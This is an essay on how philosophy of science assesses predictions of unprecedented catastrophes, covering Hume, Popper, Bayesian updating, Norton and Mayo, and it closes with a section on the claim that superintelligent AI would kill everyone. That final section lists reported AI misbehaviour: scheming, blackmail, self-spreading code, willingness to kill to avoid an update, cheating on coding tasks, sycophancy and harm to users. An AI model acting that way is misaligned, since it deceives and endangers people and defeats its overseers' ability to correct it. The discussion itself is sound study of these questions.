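# How philosophy of science evaluates predictions about events that have not yet occurred

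## Why events that have never happened are hard to test for

Most predictions concern familiar kinds of events. A farmer who expects rain and an engineer who expects a beam to hold can both rely on many past cases. Predictions about unprecedented events, meaning events of a kind with no recorded past instance, are harder to assess. Human extinction is the clearest example. It is also an existential catastrophe, the usual term for an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. People have to decide what to believe about such events beforehand, because in the worst case no one will be left to check afterwards.

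Eclipses are among the events that scientists predict best. NASA's *Eclipses During 2027* lists a total solar eclipse for 2 August 2027, and more than ten years ahead, Espenak (2016), in *Total Solar Eclipse of 2027 Aug 02*, gave the time of its greatest moment to a tenth of a second, 10:06:37.4 Universal Time. The eclipse is the 38th in a series of 71 that occur about eighteen years apart. EclipseWise, the website that publishes its own *Eclipses During 2027*, covers 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE, which astronomers calculate from a table of the positions of the Sun and Moon. Astronomers have checked calculations of this sort against many observed eclipses, so a serious error in the method would have been noticed by now.

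In the autumn of 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned the public about an event that had never happened. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", which NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* describes as "a period of darkness and extreme cold". On television that October, Sagan remarked that nobody can check a theory about the world's end by experiment, "or at least, not more than once". Rowe and Beard (2018) opened their review of the field, *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, with the line. Sagan (1986) repeated it in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, adding that very few people wish to perform the experiment. But in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) also held that apocalyptic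 predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake. The two remarks are in tension because direct evidence is scarcest for the predictions that Sagan thought needed the most evidence.

### Hume's problem, and what unprecedented events add to it

Even the eclipse prediction rests on an assumption that has no generally accepted proof. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about things we have not observed from things we have, such as expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because past loaves did. The inference assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because arguing that nature will stay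 regular since it has been regular so far assumes what needs to be proved. This is the problem of induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, some philosophers still try to answer one half of the argument or the other, some accept a weaker kind of justification, and a significant number think the problem insoluble. Hume himself still accepted the authority of experience, which he wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute.

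Hume's problem of induction applies equally to every prediction. If it were the only obstacle, a forecast of human extinction would be no harder to justify than a forecast of an eclipse.

The inference about bread starts from experience of past loaves, but an unprecedented event has no past cases to start from. Hume argued that reason alone cannot tell us the effects of an entirely new object. Even with perfect reason, Adam could not have told from the look and feel of water that a man can drown in it. Rowe and Beard make the statistical version of this point when they note that there has been no human extinction, so there is no frequency of human extinctions to work from.

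Even an event that has never happened usually has some familiar parts. Nobody has lived through a nuclear winter, but people have seen cities burn and smoke darken the sky. Sagan and the atmospheric chemist Richard Turco wrote in 1990, in a passage that Today in Science History reprints, that their prediction came from the governing physics and not from direct experience of nuclear war. But estimates built up from parts can differ greatly. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, describe a dispute over risky influenza research in which both sides calculated the chance of a global pandemic from the same two steps, a laboratory infection and a failure of biosecurity. The two sides' answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

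Engineers usually find out whether a system works by trying it. Sagan pointed to the civilian space programme, whose rockets sometimes blew up despite excellent staff and a great deal of national pride. Engineers can learn from a failed launch before the next one, but there can only be one nuclear war, Sagan wrote, so "there will not be much opportunity to learn from experience". In a note added in May 1986, days after the Chernobyl disaster, Sagan recalled that Soviet experts had put the probability of a meltdown there at 0.0001 a year. One accident makes that figure hard to believe, although it does not strictly contradict it, because an event with a yearly chance of one in ten thousand can happen in any year. The nuclear industry survived the accident and revised its estimates.

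After human extinction, nobody would be left to revise the predictions. The need for observers also distorts the existing record, because no one can look back on a disaster that would have prevented their own existence. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

### Hypotheses, confirmation and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis is a claim put forward for testing, such as the claim that soot from burning cities would stay in the upper atmosphere for months. A prediction is a statement about particular events that follows from a hypothesis together with a description of the circumstances. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, an idea the philosopher Karl Popper made famous. A falsifiable claim may be true, and it may be one that nobody can currently test. Sagan reported that, by 1986, most estimates of the fall in continental temperatures after a full-scale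 midsummer nuclear war lay between 10 and 25 °C. These estimates are falsifiable because a warm July after such a war would contradict them, but testing them would require a nuclear war.

Confirmation is the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. In ordinary English a confirmed report is an established one, but philosophers use the word for any support, however slight. For Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. They call the probability before the evidence the prior and the probability after it the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

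P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is its posterior probability given evidence E. P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of E, counting both the case where H is true and the case where it is false.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a dam has a serious hidden flaw, and an inspection then finds water seeping through the foundations. Suppose also that inspectors find seepage at 60% of flawed dams and 15% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such dams, 100 are flawed and 60 of those seep, while 900 are sound and 135 of those seep. The posterior probability that a seeping dam is flawed is therefore 60/195, or about 31%. The seepage roughly triples the probability of a flaw and so confirms the hypothesis that the dam is flawed, though the dam is still more likely to be sound. The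 strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of 60% to 15%, or four to one, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

The starting probability, or prior, also matters. A colleague who began at 1% would end at about 4% after the same inspection, and one who began at 50% would end at 80%. More evidence would bring the two together. After five independent findings, each as strong as the seepage, the first colleague would be at 91% and the second at 99.9%. Scientists with plenty of data can therefore worry less about their priors, but Beard and colleagues observe that evidence about existential risk is so sparse that the prior has a disproportionate influence on the estimate.

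It is also unclear where the prior should come from. The engineer can take the 10% from the history of other dams. The frequentist view ties probabilities to the frequencies of past events, so it gives no starting probability for extinction. Rowe and Beard report that almost everyone who assesses existential risk accepts the Bayesian view for that reason. They add that Bayes' rule only updates an existing belief, so the first number has to come from elsewhere.

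### How the wording of a prediction fixes what can count against it

"There will be a nuclear war by 2100" has an end date, so it will prove true if a war comes in 2060, for example, and false if 2100 passes without one. The author must specify in advance whether a single warhead would count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes Popper's requirement that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". The prediction can come true on any day but can fail only at the deadline, so decades of peace do not refute it, though a Bayesian would normally let them lower its probability. Many forecasts also give only a probability. Like the Chernobyl figure, "There is a 10% chance of a nuclear war by 2100" is not contradicted by either outcome.

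A prediction that something will happen, with no date attached, cannot be refuted. However many centuries pass without a nuclear war, "There will be a nuclear war some day" could still come true. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, analysed "there is" statements that set no limits of space or time. One instance verifies such a statement, but no search is wide enough to refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist", which is not refuted by failing to see a unicorn in one place, since there may be unicorns elsewhere. Popper did allow that a surrounding theory can give such a statement some testable content. Chemists looked in vain for the element with atomic number 72, now hafnium, until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties, which told them what to look for. A prediction of eventual catastrophe likewise becomes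 more testable when its author adds a mechanism with stages that people could observe beforehand. Without such additions, it has almost no testable content. Sagan noted that most species that ever lived are extinct, so few people would bet on humanity lasting for ever, and the real disagreements are about when and how it will end.

"X will never happen" is the reverse case, because a single occurrence refutes it and no amount of waiting verifies it. According to Popper, laws of nature have this form, and he restated the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine". Physicists can safely rely on that law without having fully verified it, since finding a counterexample would harm no one and would only mean correcting the textbooks. "No engineered disease will ever wipe out humanity" has the same logic, but only the catastrophe itself could conclusively refute it.

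Warnings about technology often take the form "if we build Y, X follows", which can be tested directly only if somebody builds Y. Nuclear winter is a conditional prediction of this sort. Sagan argued that even a war involving roughly 1% of some 20,000 strategic warheads looked devastating, especially if cities were the targets. Nobody has fought such a war, so the mild summers since 1983 are not evidence for or against the prediction.

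A warning that people heed can also prevent its own test. Beard and colleagues note that assessing a risk may change it, because people who take a threat seriously do more to avert it. If no disaster follows, a sceptic can say that none was coming and a supporter can say that it was averted, and the outcome fits both claims. On Martinique in 1902, a warning was tested because people did not act on it. Mount Pelée was rumbling and dropping ash, and a number of islanders, scientists among them, urged evacuation, in effect predicting that people would die if they stayed. The civil authorities told everyone not to worry, and people stayed. On 8 May the eruption killed some 26,000 people in the port of St. Pierre, by Sagan's account nearly everyone there.

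### Predictions that nobody could see come true

The people of St. Pierre could not report that the warning had been right, but people elsewhere could, and Sagan was able to retell the story eighty-three years later. After human extinction, nobody would be left to do this. If the prediction "all humans will be dead by the end of 2100" is false, anyone alive in 2101 can say so, but if it is true, no human can confirm it. People can therefore only ever see this prediction fail, and can only ever see the opposite prediction, that humanity will last beyond 2100, succeed. Sagan's limit of "not more than once" is too high here, because human observers could never verify the extinction prediction.

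A prediction of human extinction is meaningful and may be true even though nobody would survive to confirm it. People might also have excellent grounds for expecting extinction, as the last survivors of a plague could. But scoring such forecasts is a problem, because whenever people are alive to check one after its deadline, the extinction has not happened. A forecaster who always gave a probability of zero would therefore have a perfect record for as long as anyone could check it, whether the real risk over a century was one in a million or one in three.

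Predictions of existential catastrophes that leave survivors are a little easier to check. People living in the ruins of a civilisation could verify that it had collapsed, but not that the damage was permanent. "Civilisation will never recover" is a claim about all future time, so later events could refute it but never confirm it.

Before an event occurs, the grounds for believing a prediction about it are less direct. The six main ones are the results of a theory's nearer-term predictions, theoretical argument, experiments on accessible systems that stand in for the real one, computer models, the record of years without a catastrophe, and expert forecasts.

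## How evidence for a theory carries over to its untested predictions

Some physicists argue that quantum mechanics and the theory that the early universe briefly expanded at enormous speed together imply that other universes exist. Nobody can observe these universes, but the physicists argue that the two theories' successes already count as a test of them. Kragh (2012), in *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History*, asks more generally whether, after a theory has made a string of predictions that came true, its next prediction has in some sense passed a test before anyone carries one out. Kragh lists this among the points on which physicists disagree.

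Forecasts of unprecedented events raise the same question. Before a nuclear war, all the evidence about nuclear winter concerns other things, such as smoke, sunlight and air currents, and only a theory connects that evidence to nuclear winter. Philosophers disagree about how much the evidence can support the forecast through the theory, and Karl Popper thought it could give no support at all.

### Popper on theories that have passed their tests

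Popper accepted Hume's argument that experience cannot justify conclusions about things nobody has observed. In Popper's account, scientists propose a theory, deduce predictions from it and try hard to prove them wrong. He called a theory that survives severe attempts "corroborated", but insisted that this did not make it true or even probable. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) quotes Popper's description of corroboration as "a critical report on the quality of past performance". Popper added that nobody could use the report to predict future performance. On this view, even if a theory of the atmosphere has passed a thousand tests, we cannot use that record to predict whether it will pass the next one.

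The American philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that people also need predictions to act on. He told a story about a physicist on an aeroplane waiting to take off, who predicted that a child's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. A flight attendant bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that it would not, and lost. Popper's account fits this episode well as a test, because the balloon's movement refuted the theory that every loose object moves to the back. But to bet sensibly, the physicist had to decide which theory to trust before the plane accelerated.

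Popper's method rules out theories that observations have already refuted. That leaves infinitely many others, because anyone can write down a rival that agrees with the standard theory about every observation so far and disagrees about the next one. Someone could hold, for instance, that our theory of gravity is correct only until next Tuesday. If people could choose freely among the remaining theories, Salmon wrote, "we could predict anything whatever".

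Popper replied by distinguishing between relying on a theory and preferring it. He thought nobody should rely on any theory, since nobody can show that one is true, but a person who has to act should prefer the best-tested theory. His ally John Watkins argued that such a person "has nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that the person could also toss a coin, or pick the theory whose statement contains fewer characters. To explain why the best-tested theory is a better guide than these silly methods, Popper would have had to say that past success is some evidence of future success, which he denied. Popper also said that he knew of nothing more rational than critical discussion. Salmon pointed out that if Hume's sceptic is right and no method has any justification, one can defend the predictions in fortune cookies in the same way.

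Salmon's most serious example was the first man-made atomic pile, which scientists assembled under the West Stands at the University of Chicago. They had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction or it would spread to surrounding materials and engulf the city, and perhaps the whole earth. They could not treat switching it on as just another attempt to refute a theory. The philosopher of science John Norton makes the same complaint about climate policy in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*. He writes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, would struggle to persuade governments to act if it could offer only theories that nobody had refuted yet.

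Popper's advice to prefer the best-tested theory relies on the unstated assumption that past success is a guide to the future. His followers can rightly reply that nobody else has solved Hume's problem either, but it still seems better to state the assumption and ask how well it holds in the case at hand.

### Whether anyone can predict future knowledge

Popper had another argument against some forecasts, which does not depend on his rejection of induction. He directed it at writers, including Marxists, who claimed to have found laws of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of human history. He thought the second premise convincing in itself, and the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes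 his reason: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

A post on a University of Turku blog, *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, sets out two versions of that step. The first, from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, concerns concepts. To predict the invention of the wheel, someone would have to describe a wheel, and would thereby have invented it. The second concerns evidence. If a theory implies a surprising discovery that we do not yet believe in, we do not have enough reason to believe the theory, and once the discovery gives us that reason, it is too late to predict it. This version is weaker, because people sometimes have good independent grounds for a theory with surprising consequences, as the physicist with the balloon did.

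The argument matters for technology forecasts because many future technologies depend on ideas nobody has had yet. In 1900, no one could have given a detailed forecast of the atomic bomb, since physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938. A list made today of the most dangerous technologies of the next century will likewise omit any that depend on undiscovered principles. The argument applies equally to the optimistic forecast that scientists will find a defence in time, because that is also a prediction about future knowledge.

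However, Popper's argument still allows many forecasts. The Turku post points out that we can often foresee that an experiment will answer a question without foreseeing the answer. Governments pay for large fusion experiments because they expect to learn whether fusion power can be commercially useful. A forecast can also leave out details. "Somebody will build a working fusion power plant by 2060" does not describe the plant, so we can make the forecast without inventing the plant. Such a forecast may still be badly founded, and Popper's argument does not tell us how probable it is.

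Popper's argument also allows conditional predictions. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani notes that Popper's conclusion concerns the future course of history, not every prediction about people. We can safely predict, for example, that a landlord will be upset if a tenant stops paying rent. Masrani also gives a short proof that predictions about people cannot all be wrong, because we could then reverse each one and be right, though he admits this does not tell us which ones to believe. He contrasts two predictions by Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina in 2023. Milei forecast that if the government lifted its currency controls without a strong boost to confidence, inflation would climb to 150% in a good case and around 450% in a bad one. Anyone could check this once the controls were gone. Milei also predicted an "economic singularity", a future of radical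 abundance, but gave no date. Masrani counts this as the kind of prophecy Popper was attacking.

By this standard, Popper's argument hardly affects the physics of nuclear winter, which concerns what smoke would do if a war happened. The argument is a stronger objection to a forecast of when the war will happen, because inventions and political ideas could change the odds.

### How support reaches a prediction in Bayesian reasoning

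The hypothetico-deductive account, an older rival to Popper's, holds that a theory gains support when something deduced from it turns out to be true. Both accounts allow evidence to bear on a claim only if the evidence follows logically from that claim. Nothing we observe before a nuclear war follows from the statement that a nuclear winter will occur, so neither account allows evidence to bear on that prediction indirectly.

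Bayesians do not have this restriction. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, illustrate the point with a person who has yellow fingers. Yellow fingers do not cause heart disease, but they are evidence of it because they suggest that the person smokes, and smoking causes heart disease. Once we know whether the person smokes, the color of their fingers is no further evidence about heart disease. Statisticians say that smoking "screens off" the fingers from the disease.

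A theory can play the part of smoking. Let E be the evidence, T the theory and F the future event. The theory is either true or false, so the probability of F given E is the sum of two parts:

P(F | E) = P(F | T and E) × P(T | E) + P(F | not-T and E) × P(not-T | E)

This much is true of any three statements. Now suppose that E bears on F only through T, as the fingers bear on the heart only through smoking. Then, once we know whether T is true, E makes no further difference to F, and we can drop it from two of the terms:

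P(F | E) = P(F | T) × P(T | E) + P(F | not-T) × P(not-T | E)

Before the evidence came in, the same formula held with P(T) in place of P(T | E). Subtracting the old value of P(F) from the new one gives the size of the change:

P(F | E) − P(F) = [P(F | T) − P(F | not-T)] × [P(T | E) − P(T)]

So the change in the event's probability equals the change in the theory's probability multiplied by the difference between the event's probability if the theory is true and its probability if the theory is false. Suppose that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers in some group get heart disease, and that a man's yellow fingers raise the probability that he smokes from 20% to 80%. His probability of heart disease then rises from 14% to 26%. This 12-point rise is the 60-point rise in the probability that he smokes multiplied by 0.2, the difference between the two rates of heart disease.

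The formula also keeps the man's risk between 10% and 30%. It would be 30% if we were certain that he smokes and 10% if we were certain that he does not. The same reasoning applies to a theory that predicts a catastrophe. Refuting the theory does not show that the catastrophe will not happen, because it might come about in some other way. P(F | not-T) is usually the hardest number to supply, because "not-T" includes the catch-all hypothesis, the possibility that something nobody has thought of is true.

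Evidence that supports a theory does not always support the theory's predictions, as Dardashti and Hartmann note, because the evidence may also affect the predicted event in another way. Strong new evidence for the theory of nuclear winter would make the theory more probable, but it might also make a nuclear winter less probable by frightening governments into avoiding war. A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting what would happen if there were a war, since the governments' fear does not change how smoke affects sunlight.

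### When the evidence supports only one part of a theory

Suppose engineers are about to fill a reservoir to the top for the first time. One of them has a theory consisting of two claims about the dam. T1 is that a layer of sandstone lies under the western end. T2 is that the clay under the eastern end will slide when the reservoir is full, which would bring the dam down. The engineers give T1 a probability of 0.5 and T2 a probability of 0.1, and they assume the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other. The probability that both are true is therefore 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05.

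The engineers then drill at the western end. Their test indicates sandstone 90% of the time when it is there and 10% of the time when it is not. The test indicates sandstone, and this likelihood ratio of nine to one raises the probability of T1 from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the whole theory rises from 0.05 to 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, but the probability of T2 stays at 0.1. If we ignore other causes, only T2 implies a collapse, so the drilling has almost doubled the probability of a theory that predicts a collapse without making a collapse any more probable.

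Careless use of the carry-over formula hides this. Let T stand for T1 and T2 together. Before the drilling, the probability of a collapse if T was false was 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Putting that figure into the formula with the new probability of T gives a 13.8% chance of collapse, but the right answer is still 10%. The formula fails because the drilling changes both the probability of T and the probabilities of the different ways T could be false, cutting the chance that T1 is false and T2 is true from 5% to 1%.

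Philosophers call the general difficulty the tacking problem. In the hypothetico-deductive account, evidence that confirms a theory also confirms the theory with any other claim tacked on, such as Dardashti and Hartmann's example that pink dragons like raspberry marmalade. In the Bayesian calculation, the evidence raises the probability of the combined theory but not that of the claim about dragons.

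Evidence for one part of a theory sometimes supports another part. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, considers a surveyor who measures a triangle and finds that its angles add up to 180 degrees. This is evidence for Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, provided that space has the same curvature everywhere, because uniform curvature connects the triangle with the parallels. It would not be evidence for Freudian psychology, even if someone combined Freud and Euclid into a single theory.

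A similar fact could connect the two ends of the dam. Suppose the engineers learn that sandstone and weak clay tend to occur together in this valley, so that T2 has a probability of 0.18 if T1 is true and 0.02 if T1 is false. The probability of T2 is still 0.1 before the drilling, but the same drilling result now raises it to about 0.16.

Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, asks instead whether the drilling would have caught the mistake if the claim were wrong. By her definition, as Norton reports it, a test is severe if a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it. Norton's everyday example is a lamp that does not work. Replacing the bulb is a good test of the hypothesis that the old one had burnt out, because a new bulb is very unlikely to fix any other fault.

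The drilling tests T1 fairly severely, since the method would report no sandstone nine times out of ten if T1 were false. It tests the combined theory poorly, because if T1 is true and T2 is false, the combined theory is false but would still pass nine times out of ten. It does not test T2 at all, because the result in the west would have been the same whatever lay in the east.

For more than two centuries, astronomers and engineers used Newton's mechanics to make successful predictions. Newton also believed in an absolute state of rest, but this part of his theory was untested. The predictions would have been the same without it, and Norton observes that it contributed nothing to their success. By the end of the nineteenth century, in contrast, physicists could point to a particular experimental effect that supported each term in Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism.

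Warnings about catastrophes need the same inspection. A laboratory can measure precisely how much light a given amount of soot absorbs. But the measurements would be the same whether soot from burning cities stayed in the upper atmosphere for a week or a year, so they don't test the nuclear winter theory's claim about how long it stays there. For the same reason, filling a reservoir halfway cannot reveal a weakness that appears only when it is full.

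### Norton on the facts behind an inference

Norton's own account starts with two arguments about melting points. Chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C confidently conclude that all bismuth does. If a few samples of wax melt at 91 °C, it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. Both arguments have the form "some A are B, so all A are B", so the form cannot be what makes the first one good. Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" covers various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

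He thinks that all good inductive inferences work like this, depending on facts about their own subject rather than on a general rule. His slogan is "All induction is local". *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes these facts as licences, which give us a defeasible reason (one that further information can overturn) to think that the samples we have seen are representative. Sulphur is an element, for example, but it exists in several forms with different melting points.

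Facts of this kind can also help us judge whether something that has never happened could happen. Before modern chemistry, people had failed both to turn lead into gold and to make organic matter from inorganic matter. The two looked alike if judged only by those failures. Chemists later learned that lead and gold are separate elements, which gave them good reason to expect every chemical method of turning one into the other to fail. They found no such barrier between inorganic and organic matter, and earlier attempts had failed because chemists had not yet found the right methods.

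One objection is that we learn these licensing facts by induction too, so Hume's problem seems to arise again for them. Norton answers that in a mature science every claim, including every licensing fact, is supported by others in a large, tangled network, with no single principle underneath that needs its own justification. Critics can still ask what justifies the network as a whole. Norton's practical advice holds up whether or not he has answered Hume. Anyone assessing a forecast should ask which fact makes the tested cases a good guide to the untested one, and how well established that fact is. Norton allows that in a new science some claims do not yet have support from such a network and are only provisional. Forecasts about new technologies will often be provisional for the same reason.

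### Four verdicts on the dam

Suppose the engineers now dig clay samples from under the eastern end and press them in a laboratory. Every sample slips under a smaller load than the full reservoir would put on the clay. The reservoir has still never been full. Should the engineers expect a collapse?

Popper would say that T2 has survived a test it could have failed. In his view, if no rival has done better, the engineers should act on T2 and leave the reservoir unfilled, but they have no grounds for thinking that a collapse is even probable. A Bayesian would calculate how probable T2 is. If the laboratory result is twenty times as probable when T2 is true as when it is false, the probability of T2 rises from 10% to about 69%. As with the seeping dam, the answer depends on the prior.

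Mayo would ask whether sound clay would have passed the laboratory test. Digging can weaken clay, and if samples weakened this way usually slip, the result is poor evidence however many samples the engineers press. If they have ruled this out, T2 has passed a more severe test, but her account does not assign a probability to the collapse on that basis. Norton would ask whether the clay is more like bismuth or more like wax. A few samples can represent the whole layer if it settled evenly on the bed of an ancient lake, but not if a landslide left a jumble of different clays. He would accept a probability only if the engineers had a good statistical model of such deposits.

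The accounts disagree most about what the engineers may believe and much less about which evidence is worth having. None of them would count the sandstone in the west as evidence for a collapse in the east unless some fact connected the two, and all of them would give little weight to a laboratory test that sound clay would also have failed. They also disagree about whether it matters when the engineer thought of T2. Popper would give T2 less credit if she had made it up to fit the laboratory results, while Norton holds that the strength of the evidence does not depend on when anyone thought of the hypothesis.

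## Testing a theory by its nearer predictions

A theory that predicts human extinction may also predict earlier events that people can check. Nobody can test the extinction prediction itself by waiting for the outcome, as the engineers could test their dam by filling the reservoir. People checking the earlier events have to ask whether the theory's supporters predicted them or only explained them afterwards, and how much that difference matters.

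### Prediction and accommodation

A prediction is novel if the theorist did not use the predicted fact to build the theory. Fitting a theory to evidence that the theorist did use is called accommodation. A novel prediction can therefore concern a fact that was already known. When Einstein published general relativity in 1915, astronomers had known for decades about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. If Einstein did not use the shift to build his theory, it counts as a novel prediction. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) note that scholars still argue about this case, and that it is often hard to tell what a scientist relied on while building a theory.

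Philosophers were already debating in the nineteenth century whether novel predictions deserve extra credit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that a theory that predicted a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes serve to "impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not sway scientists.

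Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who developed Popper's ideas, judged whole research programmes by their novel predictions. He described a programme as having a "hard core" of claims that its supporters keep and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when observations go against them. Lakatos accepted these adjustments as long as each new version predicted some unexpected fact and some of these predictions came true. He called a programme pseudoscientific to the extent that its new versions predicted nothing new.

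The demand for novelty is too strict as a general rule about evidence. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober describe Marsha, who measures her desk, reads 150 on the tape, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. The measurement supports her hypothesis very well, even though she built the hypothesis entirely from it.

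In other cases prediction seems to matter a great deal. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined someone who watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the irregular sequence of results, and forecasts heads for the hundredth. Someone else predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second forecaster far more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 600 billion billion billion, so it is easier to believe that this person has some reliable method than that they were lucky.

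Marc Lange then changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. In this version, it hardly matters who wrote the sequence down in advance, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. So a record of successful prediction is most useful when outsiders cannot see what connects a theory's earlier claims to its later ones.

### Overfitting and fudging

Hitchcock and Sober trace the advantage of prediction to errors in data. A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through every point on a graph, but it then follows the measurement errors as well as the real pattern, and forecasts new points badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. One way to guard against it is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

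score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line has two parameters and a log-probability of −20, while a wavy curve has ten parameters and a log-probability of −15. Subtracting k gives scores of −22 for the line and −25 for the curve, so we should expect the line to forecast better even though it fits the existing data less closely.

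Hitchcock and Sober compare two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can calculate the scores of both theories, it makes no difference who predicted what. But if we don't know how the two scientists built their theories, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit the data, while Annie's close fit is no evidence that she avoided overfitting.

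Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, had a similar worry about "fudging", or bending a theory to fit a known result. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. When they learned that some materials gain weight as they burn, some of them suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. A theorist who does not yet know an awkward result cannot fudge the theory to fit it. Colleagues can sometimes spot fudging, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lipton's argument relies on scientists being imperfect judges of how well such a change fits the rest of a theory.

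Both arguments make prediction valuable as a sign of something else, such as simplicity or coherence. John Maynard Keynes thought that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other grounds for it, and those grounds give it its extra credibility.

In 2023 the philosopher Pekka Syrjänen argued that the advantage of prediction remains unproven. The arguments from overfitting and fudging depend on a factual claim they don't establish, that accommodators make these mistakes more often than predictors do. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles the cases where prediction helps. Predictors can also mislead, since anyone can publish many forecasts and advertise only the ones that came true. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation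 has an advantage too, because when a scientist builds a theory to fit the data, it is less likely that anyone manipulated the data to fit the theory.

So prediction doesn't automatically deserve extra weight. It still deserves some when a theory is informal, with no parameters to count and no clear record of how its authors arrived at it, as is often the case with theories about future catastrophes.

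### The thesis that superintelligent AI would kill everyone

The best-known current dispute about nearer predictions concerns artificial intelligence. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their claim that if anyone builds one with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents this outcome as the one "easy call" that Yudkowsky and Soares think people can make about AI.

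The reasoning starts from how developers make AI systems. They use gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers step by step to improve the system's score in training. They do not write the AI's goals themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that enjoy ice cream and invented birth control. They expect training to leave an AI with strange, unintended preferences that almost certainly conflict with human survival. They argue that such an AI, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences, and that safety measures would have to work on the first try.

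The prediction that a superintelligence built by current methods would kill everyone is conditional and has no date. It is falsifiable, because if people built one and were still alive long afterwards, they would have good reason to reject the prediction. But nobody can safely run that test, so the debate now focuses on existing AI systems.

### The charge that the theory makes no earlier predictions

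In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) write that a theory about current training methods is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems". They ask for a theory with evidence behind it, not an example of a hostile superintelligence, which they agree would be an unreasonable demand. They have a stake in the dispute, since they run an AI company, Mechanize, and open their reply by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, but this does not affect their argument.

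Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the dangers of AI well before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The critics also object that the two men foresaw neither these models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that their theory had been compatible with the new evidence all along. The objection resembles Lakatos's complaint about programmes whose supporters only ever adjust the protective belt.

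Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that an AI with good motives and an AI with strange ones would both be helpful in ordinary conditions. The difference should appear in unusual cases, and they list six:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, schemed, attempted blackmail and tried to write self-spreading malicious code.
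- Nine of ten models in a fictional scenario designed by Anthropic showed a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, often cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

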